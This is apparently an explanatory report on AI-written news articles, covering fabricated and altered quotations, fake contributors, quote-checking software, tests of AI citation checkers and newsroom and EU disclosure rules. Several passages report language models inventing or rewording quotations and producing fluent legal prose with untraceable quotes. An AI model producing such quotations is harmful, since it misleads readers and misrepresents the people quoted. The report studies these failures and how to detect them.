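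Each group had only 100 articles, so the error rates are imprecise. The 95% ranges are roughly 32% to 51% for the AI-generated articles and 2% to 11% for the human-written ones. In this sample, the AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain an error, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 20. Bias is harder to estimate. The researchers briefly described the check but did not mention whether the reviewers knew which articles were labeled AI-generated, and reviewers who expect hallucinations may look harder for them.

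Weaker newsrooms could explain part of the gap. A newspaper that has lost most of its editors has more reason to use AI and is less likely to catch mistakes, whether they come from AI or a reporter. The researchers do not describe matching the two groups of articles by newspaper or topic. A fairer test would compare AI-generated and human-written articles on the same subjects from the same newspapers.

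Newsroom quality probably doesn't explain the whole difference in error rates. Most human-written articles in the collection also came from smaller newspapers, and only 5% of those checked had an error. If weak editing explained the whole difference, human-written articles at the papers that use AI heavily would have an error rate of around 40%.

At some outlets the two causes are hard to separate. The collection included one newspaper, the Argonaut, that seemed to consist entirely of AI-generated articles by invented reporters. A single writer at the business site Quartz published at least 52 articles on October 8, 2026 (Waugh, 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*), too many for anyone to check the quotations in a day.

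If the rates hold across the whole collection, about 4,000 AI-generated articles would have contained an error, or roughly 2% of everything the newspapers published. About 8,500 human-written articles would also have contained errors, a higher number because there were so many more human-written articles overall. Both estimates are rough and exclude the mixed articles.

### How many of the errors are false quotations

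Russell and colleagues name fabricated quotes among the typical errors, along with wrong statistics and dates, but they do not report how many of the 41 articles contained one, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. One of the four examples they print concerns quotations. Most of the quotes in a Suncoast News article about a Board of Commissioners meeting do not appear in the transcript. The majority are altered quotations, which resemble something a speaker said but use different words.

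The other three examples are a wrong expiry date for a federal programme, a wrong figure for women on Medicaid, and a newspaper's false claim that it prints five days a week. The Medicaid sentence begins "We know that", which sounds like speech. If the article quoted a speaker accurately, the speaker made the mistake, not a model. The researchers chose the four examples as illustrations, so one in four isn't an estimate either. Even if all 41 articles had contained a false quotation, AI-generated articles with one would make up about 2% of the whole collection, and the real figure is presumably well below that.

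AI-text detectors can't show how common fabricated quotations are in newspapers, because they analyze only the wording and don't compare quotations with recordings or transcripts. Both genuine and false quotations can contain human or AI wording.

| | The person said or approved the words | The person did not |
|---|---|---|
| A human chose the wording | An ordinary interview quote | Jayson Blair's invented quotes |
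| A language model chose the wording | A chatbot-drafted statement that the speaker approved | The false Shambaugh quotes in Ars Technica |

At best, a detector can distinguish AI-written quotations from human-written ones, but an editor needs to know whether the quoted person said the words. Even detecting AI writing is difficult here, because most quotations are only a sentence or two long and detectors are less reliable on short passages.

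Russell and colleagues ran quotations of more than 50 words through Pangram separately. Among flagged articles with at least one such quotation, 76.1% had at least one that Pangram classified as human-written. The researchers take this as a sign that many AI-generated articles contain authentic quotes. The evidence is weak, because human wording doesn't show that the named person said those words, and an article with one real quotation can also contain a false one.

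They also found that of 1,376 articles containing an AI-worded quotation, 973, or 71%, were otherwise human-written. In one of these, a Calexico Chronicle article about a school grant, the reporter had probably received the quotation in a prepared statement. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026), an article written for Pangram, reports that 48% of the releases on the distribution service PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI-generated text, about twice the share of a year earlier. A newspaper that treated every AI-worded quotation as a fabrication would therefore be wrong about many that the people quoted had approved.

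## How quotations and contributors are checked

To find out whether a quotation is false, someone has to compare it with what the person said or wrote. Newspaper and book editors seldom do this during ordinary editing, since they can judge structure, fairness and language from the draft alone. They may question a quotation that seems odd, but they usually accept the reporter's word that it is in the notes.

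### What editors take on trust

Reporters in turn trust people outside the newsroom. Reach, a large British newspaper publisher, told Press Gazette that its journalists rely on databases, PR agencies and brands to verify experts before offering them for comment. Reach conceded that those checks had fallen short in the case Press Gazette raised. The owner of ResponseSource, one of the databases, acted against the supposed expert because of how that person had responded to questions from a Press Gazette reporter.

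Some magazines employ fact-checkers, who take no part in the reporting. The writer gives the fact-checker a draft annotated with the source of each statement, along with the recordings, documents and phone numbers. The fact-checker then checks the article line by line. For a story about the flood engineer, the fact-checker would listen to the interview, read the council's papers and phone the engineer to confirm the facts. Listening to the interview can reveal even a quotation that was cut misleadingly, because the fact-checker hears the rest of the sentence.

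Checking quotations and contributors takes time that few newsrooms have. Fact-checkers were traditionally interns or junior reporters, according to The Grind's *Catching Junk AI Stories*, and publishers facing cuts got rid of those jobs early.

Editors without a fact-checker have to spot false quotations themselves, and the ones a model produces rarely look wrong. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Verma (2026), drawing on earlier work by Mik, argues in *Is this Citation on Point?* that fluent, plausible text encourages people to rely on AI-written legal documents even when nothing supports the claims. That argument is about lawyers, but editors work under similar pressure and read even faster.

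Fluent prose is weak evidence that the quotations in it are real, as an experiment with Canadian law shows. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 1,530 examples of legal reasoning that quoted statutes word for word. When they gave the trained model the relevant statute, they could trace 80.2% of its quotations to the text. When they withheld the statute, the share fell to 16.8%, but the model still wrote fluent legal prose with quotations. Without the statute, the untrained version often produced incomplete or garbled answers, which a reader would notice at once.

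Under the science magazine Quanta's *AI Editorial Policy*, staff treat anything an AI tool produces as unvetted source material. This is sensible because reporters already know how to handle unvetted tips, however well written.

### What outlets changed

After publishing the false Shambaugh quotations, Ars Technica adopted a stricter rule, which Tobitt quotes. Anything the site attributes to a named source must come from the reporter's direct work with interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents. Staff must not use AI tools to generate, extract or summarise material and then attribute it to a named source. The ban covers paraphrases and descriptions of a person's views as well as direct quotations.

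Including paraphrases is wise, because searching for matching words can't verify them. The evidence on copying alone doesn't justify such a broad ban on extraction, since most recent models copied medical guidelines almost perfectly when researchers told them to. But a complete ban is easier to follow on deadline than a rule with exceptions, and it makes the reporter read the source.

It is less clear that the ban alone would have stopped Benj Edwards. He pasted the blog post into ChatGPT to find out why another tool had refused it, so he might not have thought he was extracting anything. The requirement to work directly from the source would have covered what he did. But the rule, as Tobitt quotes it, doesn't require an editor to compare the quotations with the source, so a reporter can break it by accident without anyone noticing.

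Wired already required a fact-check and a senior edit for new contributors, but it published Margaux Blanchard's article without either. The magazine told Press Gazette that the head of its research desk examined the article only after publication. Editors may have thought a light feature about weddings in Minecraft needed little checking, but such exceptions make it easier for impostors to get published.

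Business Insider has revealed less about its checks. *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025) reprinted a memo in which editor in chief Jamie Heller told staff that the site had "bolstered" its verification, but the memo gave no details. One of the removed essays was credited to "Tim Stevensen", who had sent a photograph that supposedly showed him with his two daughters. The Daily Beast found that a London newspaper had published the same picture months earlier, after a man named Gregory Stowe submitted it. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, might have found the earlier version in a minute.

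Other changes concern material from outside the newsroom. According to Tobitt, the Chicago Sun-Times now requires licensed editorial content to meet its own standards and identifies it as coming from a third party. This would prevent a repeat of the "Heat Index", which the paper published without reading, provided that staff read future supplements. Ponsford (2025) reported in *PR industry alarmed at rise of fake commenters exposed by Press Gazette* that publishers were reviewing how they use journalist-request services after Press Gazette exposed fake experts in April 2025. One national publisher warned all its freelancers.

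The New York Times also emailed its freelancers a reminder in 2026 that they must not submit anything that AI tools have generated, modified or enhanced, as Harrison Dupré reported in Futurism. The reminder may stop an honest reviewer from running a draft through an AI tool, as Alex Preston did, but an impostor will ignore it. Honest writers can follow the rule only if they know about it. The Australian site Crikey took down four articles by a contributor who had used ChatGPT to proofread and suggest phrasing, and its editor admitted that nobody had sent the contributor the guidelines beforehand.

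### Checking that a contributor is real

The Grind's volunteer editors learned to check writers while producing a special issue on food. They had received more than 50 pitches and accepted about 24, some from writers with no published work. When they called a writer who had made up two Toronto restaurants, the writer claimed to be an expert researcher who had also written about places in China without visiting them. The writer confessed only after the editors asked for the restaurants' contact details.

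The editors then asked other writers how to reach the people they had quoted. Two supplied phone numbers beginning with 555, a prefix films use for fictional numbers. Another sent the website of a labour organiser's supposed workplace, which showed an "under construction" page. When an editor rang the number on it, the person who answered had never heard of the organisation. One expert replied to emails and discussed a time for a fact-checking video call, but never joined the call and stopped replying.

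An email reply is weak evidence that a source exists, because the writer may control the address. A callback is much stronger evidence if the editor finds the contact details independently, for example by phoning the university where the expert supposedly works. An editor can also ask for the interview recording, since half an hour of natural conversation is much harder to fake than a written quotation, although voice-cloning software has made it easier.

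Video calls have become a common way to check a writer's identity, but they prove less than they seem to. On January 21, 2026, three editors at The Tyee received nearly identical pitches under different names within three minutes. The Tyee answered two of them, and both senders replied with a link to the same portfolio. Krichel (2026), in *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?*, describes asking one of the senders for a video call and expecting nobody to turn up, but a young man joined four minutes late. On a second call, he said he lived in Nigeria, worked part-time as a journalist and web designer, and did not plan to speak to any sources. He denied using AI.

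The call showed The Tyee that a person existed, but his answer about sources was more useful because it ruled out the kind of article he had offered. Refusing to appear on video can also be revealing. Victoria Goldiee agreed to a video call with Nicholas Hune-Brown, then said at the last minute that she could only use audio.

A pitch that fits a publication well is no longer much evidence that the writer is genuine. City AM's magazine editor gave ChatGPT a few recent issues and asked for feature ideas, and two of them came worryingly close to articles the editor was already considering. Jimmy Thomson, editor in chief of Canada's National Observer, commissioned an article on short-term rentals in Indigenous territories because the writer seemed to know the publication. The draft had no characters or named sources. Thomson dropped the story after five AI detectors rated about 80% of it as probably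 AI-generated. The writer had used a name that the Washington Post had connected with the articles Business Insider removed.

These checks take a lot of time. The Grind's editors spent a week chasing people who didn't exist and delayed the issue by another week to check the remaining articles and commission replacements. City AM's editor spent "so many hours" trying to identify a single contributor. The Local now gets annotated drafts from all its freelancers, which makes each article slower to write but easier to check. The annotations help only if someone checks them, because a writer who makes up an interview can also make up the note that supports it.

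Much of the harm falls on new writers. By May 2026, neither Thomson nor Hune-Brown had put out another open call for pitches, and both relied on writers they knew. Thomson would like a portal, perhaps run by the Canadian Association of Journalists, where writers could prove who they are before pitching. Hune-Brown is meeting young writers for coffee before they pitch, though he pointed out that Goldiee had introduced herself months before her first proposal. Krichel also cites a Reuters Institute article based on 45 freelancers and editors who answered a call-out. Some blamed AI for a loss of work, some were getting more work, and some saw no change.

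The evidence that the new checks work consists of individual catches like Thomson's. These catches show that asking about sources can expose an invented article, but not how many still get through.

### How a quote checker works

Software can compare a quotation with its source in a fraction of a second, and the method needs no language model.

1. **Find the source.** The program collects each passage in quotation marks. The reporter supplies the text it should come from, such as a transcript or a saved copy of a web page.
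2. **Normalise both texts.** The program ignores capitals, line breaks, double spaces, the difference between curly and straight quotation marks, and the comma or full stop at the end.
3. **Look for an exact match.** The program searches the source for the same words in the same order.
4. **Allow marked omissions.** If the quotation contains three dots, the program splits it there and looks for each piece, in the right order.
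5. **Score the near matches.** If it finds no match, the program picks the most similar passage. It counts how many words someone would have to change, add or remove to turn the quotation into that passage.

The score in the last step is

score = 1 − (number of changes ÷ number of words in the quotation)

Suppose the transcript of the flood engineer's interview contains the sentence "We did not plan for a flood this size, and we should have." A simple checker would give these results for four false versions of that sentence.

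| Kind | What the newspaper prints | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered quotation | "We failed to plan for this flood," the engineer said. | 57% | Flagged |
| Misattribution | "We did not plan for a flood this size, and we should have," the mayor said. | 100% | Passed |
| Wholly fabricated quotation | "I warned the council about that wall for years," the engineer said. | 11% | Flagged |
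| Misleading cut | "We did not plan for a flood this size," the engineer said. | 100% | Passed |

Three of the altered quotation's seven words differ from the nearest passage, "We did not plan for a flood", which gives a score of 1 − 3/7, or 57%. An editor who sees the two side by side can restore the engineer's words or remove the quotation marks. The fabricated sentence shares only the word "for" with the real one. A score that low means the reporter either supplied the wrong source or has a quotation that nobody said.

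The program can catch the misattribution only if the transcript labels each speaker. It can then compare the label with the name in the article and find that the engineer said the sentence. The misleading cut is harder to catch, because newspapers shorten quotations all the time and most cuts do no harm. The program can at least show the editor the whole sentence and those around it, which makes the missing admission easy to see.

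A high score does not justify printing a quotation. "We did plan for a flood this size, and we should have" leaves out only the word "not" from the transcript, so it scores 92%, far more than the altered quotation in the table, despite reversing the speaker's meaning. Replacing "not" with an ellipsis, as in "We did ... plan for a flood this size", passes the test for marked omissions, because both pieces occur in the transcript in the right order. A good checker should therefore display the words that an ellipsis replaces.

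Xu and colleagues used a program based on this method to sort the quotations in their collection of legal examples into six levels. The first three cover exact matches, matches after the program has tidied the spacing, and matches after it has also removed features such as quotation marks and section notes. Quotations in the fourth level join genuine pieces from different places in the statute. In the fifth, the program finds at least half of the pieces, and the sixth covers everything else. The researchers discarded any question with a quotation in the last two levels.

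They added the fourth level because the model that wrote their answers often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its sub-paragraphs and left out the text between. A plain search would have flagged those quotations as fabricated, although lawyers would accept them. A newspaper should be stricter, because readers assume that the speaker said a quoted sentence without a break. Joining two remarks made ten minutes apart, with no ellipsis, creates a sentence the speaker never said.

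How closely a quotation must match its source depends on the purpose of the check. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for earlier work resembling a new scientific paper. When a language model reports that two papers share a passage, ordinary software searches both papers for it and accepts the passage if its confidence is at least 0.6 out of 1. A rough match is good enough for this purpose because it still leads a reviewer to the right place, but in a newspaper it should only prompt someone to look at the source.

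### Interviews and recordings

A quote checker has to compare Edwards's draft with the blog post itself. If it uses his outline notes instead, every false quotation passes, because the notes contain the same false words. An interview has no published original, so without a recording the reporter's notes may be the only record, and nobody else can tell whether they are accurate.

Even with a recording, the program needs a transcript, and transcripts contain mistakes. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) describes encountering this problem while building an automated podcast about the United States Congress. The podcast takes quotations from the Congressional Record, the lightly edited official account, and has to find the same words in an automatic transcript of the audio. The official text might have "U.S." where the transcript has "United States". The two also divide sentences differently,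 and speech recognition adds errors. McCammon notes that models asked to return quotations verbatim may still change punctuation, contractions or a few words.

A genuine quotation can therefore fail an exact match, but it is more dangerous when a wrong quotation passes. If the engineer says "We didn't plan for this" and the software writes "We did plan for this", a checker will approve a quotation that reverses the engineer's meaning. The error can only be caught by listening to the recording.

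An editor can check a quotation against a recording without listening to all of it. Most transcription software records when each sentence was spoken, so a checking tool that finds the quoted sentence can also play the ten seconds around it. This is most useful for long recordings, such as Senator Cory Booker's 25-hour speech in 2025, which contained about 13,000 sentences.

### Letting software copy the words

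A tool can avoid rewording quotations if the language model never writes them. The software first splits the transcript into numbered sentences, each labeled with its speaker. A reporter might then ask for an engineer's main remarks about planning, and the model returns only sentence numbers, such as 14. Ordinary software copies sentence 14 and its speaker's name into the draft. If the model returns a number that doesn't exist, the software reports an error.

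With this design, the model cannot alter or invent a quotation, because the software copies whole sentences from the transcript. This also keeps "and we should have" in the quotation. The model can't attribute the engineer's sentence to the mayor, as long as the transcript identifies the speakers correctly. It could still leave out an important qualification in sentence 15.

McCammon's podcast comes close to this. A model chooses quotations from the Congressional Record. Later, a model finds them in the transcript and returns only their start and end times. The program plays that part of the recording, so listeners hear the politician's own voice.

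McCammon tested the search on a transcript of about 2,800 sentences with six models from Google and OpenAI. In a separate series of tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the exact start and end of about 95–96% of verbatim quotations when it could reason first and had the transcript in the best layout. Many of the errors were off by a single sentence, which happened about 5% of the time with the best layout and 12–16% with a worse one. In a newspaper, such an error would produce a genuine quotation that doesn't make the intended point, so a reporter would still have to read what the software copied.

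Quotations that differ slightly from the transcript were harder to find. McCammon first used an ordinary matching program to find a short stretch of likely text, then gave the language model only that text. This raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and set-up. It also halved the average waiting time to about 8 seconds and cut the cost of each correct answer from about 5.5 cents to less than half a cent. When a quotation was not in the transcript, the system correctly reported this in 95–100% of tests. For verbatim quotations, McCammon recommends ordinary search without a language model because it is cheaper and faster.

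Software that copies quotations by location also copies any mistake in the transcript. The model may still write a misleading sentence around an accurate quotation, and a later AI edit can change the quotation itself. Google's NotebookLM uses only part of this design, because it cites passages but the model still writes the answers. Ars Technica's rule would forbid even copying by location, because an AI tool would still choose which of the engineer's words to extract.

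### How well AI checkers find errors

If nobody supplies the source a quote checker needs, an AI agent can search for it. The best measurements of how well this works come from law, where court opinions are public and lawyers cite them in a standard form, so researchers can plant errors and count how many an agent finds. Such checks are also needed there, since Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

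The researchers built a test from 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 were excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were statements by language models about what a court had decided. The errors included cases that don't exist, names attached to the wrong case, wrong page numbers, false accounts of a ruling and misquotations. The researchers made the misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, for example changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions".

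The researchers tested the models on 390 of the texts and gave most models a legal database, web search and up to 30 steps for each excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with similar tools. The numbers below are their results per 100 errors in the texts.

| System | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58 | 42 | 100 |
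| GPT-5 with search tools | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 67 | 33 | 329 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | 20 |

GPT-5 with search tools found the most errors, but most of its flags were wrong. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms and missed more than a third of the errors. More than half of the test texts contained an error. If errors are much rarer in a newspaper, a larger share of the flags there would be wrong, as with AI detectors.

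GPT-5 found 95.2% of the misquotations, compared with 83.2% of the false accounts of a ruling and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and reached the limit of 30 in 29.5% of the test excerpts. Once someone has the text of the court's opinion, a simple search for the quoted words will catch every swapped synonym, so the agent is mainly useful for finding the opinion.

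Missing sources caused many of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that the agents could not look up in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed many of the others elsewhere. This problem would be worse for news quotations, because a remark at a council meeting or on the phone may appear nowhere online. An agent's failure to find such a quotation is a reason to ask the reporter for the recording, but it is weak evidence that the quotation is fabricated.

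The agents also found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs. So a checker that an outlet buys to catch AI mistakes may also catch mistakes made by its reporters.

Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, gave each model the cited text, so it did not have to search for it, and asked whether the text supported the claim in the legal document. Some citations were genuine. In others, Verma had replaced the case with a different one or changed only the page number. The table shows results for four of the 14 model configurations on citations from court opinions.

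| Model | Wrong cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Genuine citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Replacing the case usually changed the subject, and the models detected the change. Verma found that the models often accepted a different page of the same opinion because it tended to cover the same subject. A newspaper's AI checker could likewise accept a quotation that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim beside it.

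Some of the missed pages may not have been errors, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Three legal analysts checked a sample of 23 citations from each of the two collections Verma used. They agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Some labels may therefore be wrong, but not enough to explain why the models missed 40% or more of the changed pages. The models did better on briefs, where they caught 52–83% of the wrong pages. AI companies have also released stronger models since.

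Telling the models explicitly to check for support on the cited page raised the share of wrong pages they caught by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions, but they also flagged more genuine citations. A newsroom that adopts such a tool faces the same tradeoff. A magazine with a fact-checker can look into many false alarms, but editors on a daily news desk would soon ignore a tool that wrongly flagged a third of their reporters' genuine quotations, even if it caught more of the false ones.

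## Disclosure of AI use and records of where text came from

Ars Technica's new rule covers quotations, but newsroom AI policies more often start with whether AI may write any of the article. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review reported that most newsrooms with an AI policy explicitly ban generative AI for writing and image creation. Other outlets let AI produce some text if a journalist reviews it, and a few have a desk that openly publishes AI-assisted articles.

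### What newsroom rules allow

| Outlet and writers | May AI write text for publication? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | No, by default | Exceptions need unusual circumstances and approval |
| New York Times freelancers | No | AI is allowed only for "high-level" brainstorming |
| New York Times newsroom | AI may help with parts of the work | Editors review the result, and readers learn of substantial use |
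| Associated Press (AP) | Translations, headlines and summaries | A journalist reviews everything the AI produces |
| Future, a magazine publisher | No new articles | AI may condense or repurpose finished human text |
| Cleveland.com's Express Desk | Yes | Staff review and edit, and the desk's name replaces a reporter's |

The New York Times is much stricter with freelancers than with its own staff. The policy that Harrison Dupré quotes bans freelancers from submitting AI-written or AI-edited text, as well as anything they have put into an AI tool. A freelancer who asked ChatGPT whether a finished draft made sense would therefore break the rule by submitting it, even if the draft was unchanged.

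Times staff have separate guidelines and approved tools. Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025) reports that the Times opened AI training to the newsroom and introduced its own tool, Echo. The newsroom's 2024 principles, reprinted in InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles*, require any use of generative AI to begin with facts that journalists have vetted. The paper's most serious known AI misquotation, the false Pierre Poilievre quotation, appeared under the byline of its Canada bureau chief, a member of the staff trusted to use these tools.

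AP has gradually loosened its rules on AI. Amanda Barrett announced the agency's first guidance in 2023 in *Standards around generative AI*, writing that AP did not see AI as a replacement for journalists in any way. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes a later experiment with Spanish translations, which AP's Spanish-language staff edit. By July 2026, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), journalists could also use AI for early research, transcription and summaries of documents, but not as a substitute for checking sources or facts. White (2026), in *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI*, lists another AP announcement in October, so these rules may already have changed.

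Peter Vandermeersch ended up with false quotations by using AI to summarise documents. AP's mandatory review would catch a false quotation only if the journalist opened the original document. McClatchy's reporters missed an error despite a similar rule. Columbia Journalism Review points out that the AI system gave them extra work, because they now have to look for mistakes they would never have made themselves.

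Cleveland.com gives readers some information before they start an article, but the Express Desk uses the same description for all its articles. So a reader can't tell whether AI drafted a whole story or tidied one paragraph, or whether anyone compared the quotations with a reporter's notes. Some journalists object to the arrangement itself, including Lionel Barber, a former editor of the Financial Times, who called it "beyond dumb" (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026).

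### Four disputed opinion articles

Opinion pages are harder to regulate because many contributors are not professional writers, and some are used to having others write for them. In 2026, four outlets dealt with contributors' use of AI in different ways.

| Author and outlet | Reported use of AI | What the outlet did |
|---|---|---|
| Ricardo Hausmann, Financial Times | Condensed a longer draft | Kept the column and added a note that it broke the rules |
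| Stanley Druckenmiller, Wall Street Journal | Helped draft the column | Defended it and added no disclosure |
| Cath Ellis, Sydney Morning Herald | Summarised the author's own material and structured the article | Removed it |
| Jo Tarnawsky, Crikey | Proofread, and suggested subheadings and phrasing | Removed it and three earlier articles |

Hausmann, a Harvard economist, wrote about Donald Trump's tariffs in August. Some readers suspected he had used AI, and the Financial Times added its note three days after publication, according to Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article*. The note said the paper's code "specifically prohibits" AI in the writing process. The code as Tobitt quotes it does allow approved exceptions, but Hausmann evidently had no approval.

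Less than two weeks later, on August 24, the Wall Street Journal published a column by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticizing Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had once worked with him, for intervening in the bond market. In NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller said he now wrote everything with AI, for the same reason he used a calculator for mathematics. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message." He denied that AI had written the whole column and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

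Pangram rated Hausmann's column 79% AI and Druckenmiller's 100%, though neither score measures how much of the argument was the author's own. The Financial Times objected to Hausmann's use of AI, which began with his own draft, while the Journal defended Druckenmiller's, which may have been more extensive.

Ellis, a professor at Western Sydney University, wrote her article about her research on academic integrity and AI's effect on higher education. The university told the Herald that she had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material to Microsoft's Copilot, which summarised it and provided prompts for the early drafts. Ellis said that she had written the article "with AI" and that this was very different from having AI write it. Her university called her use of AI "sophisticated and appropriate". The Herald's executive editor, Luke McIlveen, replied that AI cannot be used to write stories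 for publication.

In March, Toby Walsh, an AI professor, complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of the latest Crikey article by Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister. She replied that she had used ChatGPT to "sense check" and proofread it, and sometimes to find better phrasings. The Saturday Paper, which also bans AI in its journalism, was more lenient. It kept an article of hers online and added a note that she had made limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus.

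A third Australian publisher, Are Media, allowed similar help. In July, its magazine Marie Claire Australia accidentally printed a comment that a chatbot had made about its own wording. Are Media said that the reporter had used AI to refine the text and that company policy allowed this. Crikey had not sent Tarnawsky its guidelines, so she could hardly have known which of these standards applied there.

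The Martello Journal, a literary magazine, apologised in *We Got Hosed* (2026) for publishing a work that two detectors rated as certainly AI-generated. The contributor denied this but had no notes or drafts to show. The editors did not remove the work or name the contributor, partly because their submission guidelines had never prohibited AI.

### What an author's name promises

The Financial Times's rule makes most sense if writing is part of thinking. A columnist who has to find the right word for a claim also has to decide how strongly to make it. When a program condenses a 2,000-word draft to 800 words, it can drop qualifications, so that "tariffs may raise prices" becomes "tariffs raise prices". If an economist approves the shorter version without noticing the change, readers will mistake the program's emphasis for the economist's considered judgement. Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism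 ethics at the University of Alabama, told NOTUS that using AI raises doubts about how much time and thought went into a piece.

*Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) reprints part of a column on the dispute by Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion pages. Gigot forbids his own staff to let AI draft a column or editorial but is more lenient with outside contributors, whereas the Times trusts its staff more than outsiders. Gigot argues that people read Druckenmiller for his decades in the markets, not his prose. Politicians and chief executives have long employed speechwriters, and Gigot sees little difference between that and using AI to streamline an essay. A complete ban also favours people who write easily in English or can afford a human ghostwriter.

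Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter about journalism, asks in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing* (2026) whether it makes sense to forbid people to condense their own text with AI. The publisher Future apparently thinks it doesn't, since its policy bans new articles generated by AI but allows AI to turn finished human text into shorter sections. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, argues for original writing, or at least full transparency about who did the writing.

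Gigot's test is better for the narrower problem of false attribution. Druckenmiller plainly approved the column, so the byline is accurate, and a reporter who attributes a sentence from it to him is quoting him accurately. However, his approval doesn't verify any facts or quotations the AI added. The test also depends on knowing the author. The Journal had dealt with Druckenmiller for years, but an editor applying it to an unknown freelancer would have only the freelancer's word.

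The Journal did not add a disclosure even after Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI, according to a Washington Post report carried by Jewish World Review, and the test also does not explain why. In To Vima's summary of his column, Gigot doubted that a disclosure rule could work, because editors might have to question every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot. He suggested that Druckenmiller's real offence was admitting that he had used AI.

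The practical difficulty is smaller than Gigot suggests. The Washington Post already makes guest writers confirm that AI did not create or manipulate their submission, and editors could just as easily use a form to ask what writers used AI for. In its *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, The Yale Review expects writers to note briefly where AI-generated material appears prominently in a submission and explain how they used it.

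Other editors mostly disagree with the Journal. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* that Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied would accept AI-written opinion pieces. LoGiurato (2026) reports in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some of the Journal's reporters and their union worried about the precedent. Druckenmiller's financial readers seemed to care less. Axios found in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) that they paid more attention to his criticism of Bessent than to his style.

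Strict rules do not keep AI text from being published, though. For *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026), the news site Semafor ran the AI detector Pangram on 310 guest articles that the Times, the Post and the Journal had published over a month. Pangram labelled ten as AI and 40 as partly AI. Of those 50, 12 were in the Times, which prohibits using AI to develop or draft guest essays, and 17 were in the Post, leaving 21 in the Journal. The papers can't be ranked without knowing how many guest articles each one published.

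A Post article by the Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell scored 100%. Schnell told Semafor that the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. His admitted use conflicts with the Post's rule against manipulating a submission with AI, but a writer can easily see such help as ordinary editing.

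### Labelling laws and press regulators

In the European Union, the main rule on labelling AI-written news is Article 50(4) of the AI Act. It requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

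Most newspapers can meet both conditions. A newspaper could publish an AI-drafted report on the flood wall without a label if an editor read it first. The Hausmann and Druckenmiller columns would probably have needed no label, because newspapers edited them and took responsibility for them. The rule has more effect on publishers that skip review. If Ventures Media again published unreviewed AI articles on its Belgian magazine sites, it would have to disclose the use of AI in any articles about public affairs, though fashion advice might not count as a matter of public interest.

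The exception also does not explicitly require anyone to compare quotations with their sources. An editor who improves the headline and approves the story has arguably reviewed it, even if the flood engineer never said the words quoted in the second paragraph.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in. Such a mark could help an editor notice that a freelancer's draft came from a chatbot, but rewriting or translating the text can weaken or remove it.

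World Commerce Review reports that the Act's transparency rules have come into effect, while the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Both were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The delay does not excuse newspapers from disclosure, since the high-risk rules concern uses such as screening job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of existing systems more time to add the detectable marks, but the proposal did not change the publishers' duty. In December 2026, a publisher must therefore disclose when text it publishes on public affairs is AI-generated and unreviewed.

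The Commission has also worked with outside experts on a voluntary code of practice for marking and labelling AI content. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common label. Publishers that rely on the exception would also record who reviewed the text and when. Such a record would be more useful than a general promise of human oversight because, after an error, an editor could see who approved the article and ask them what they had checked.

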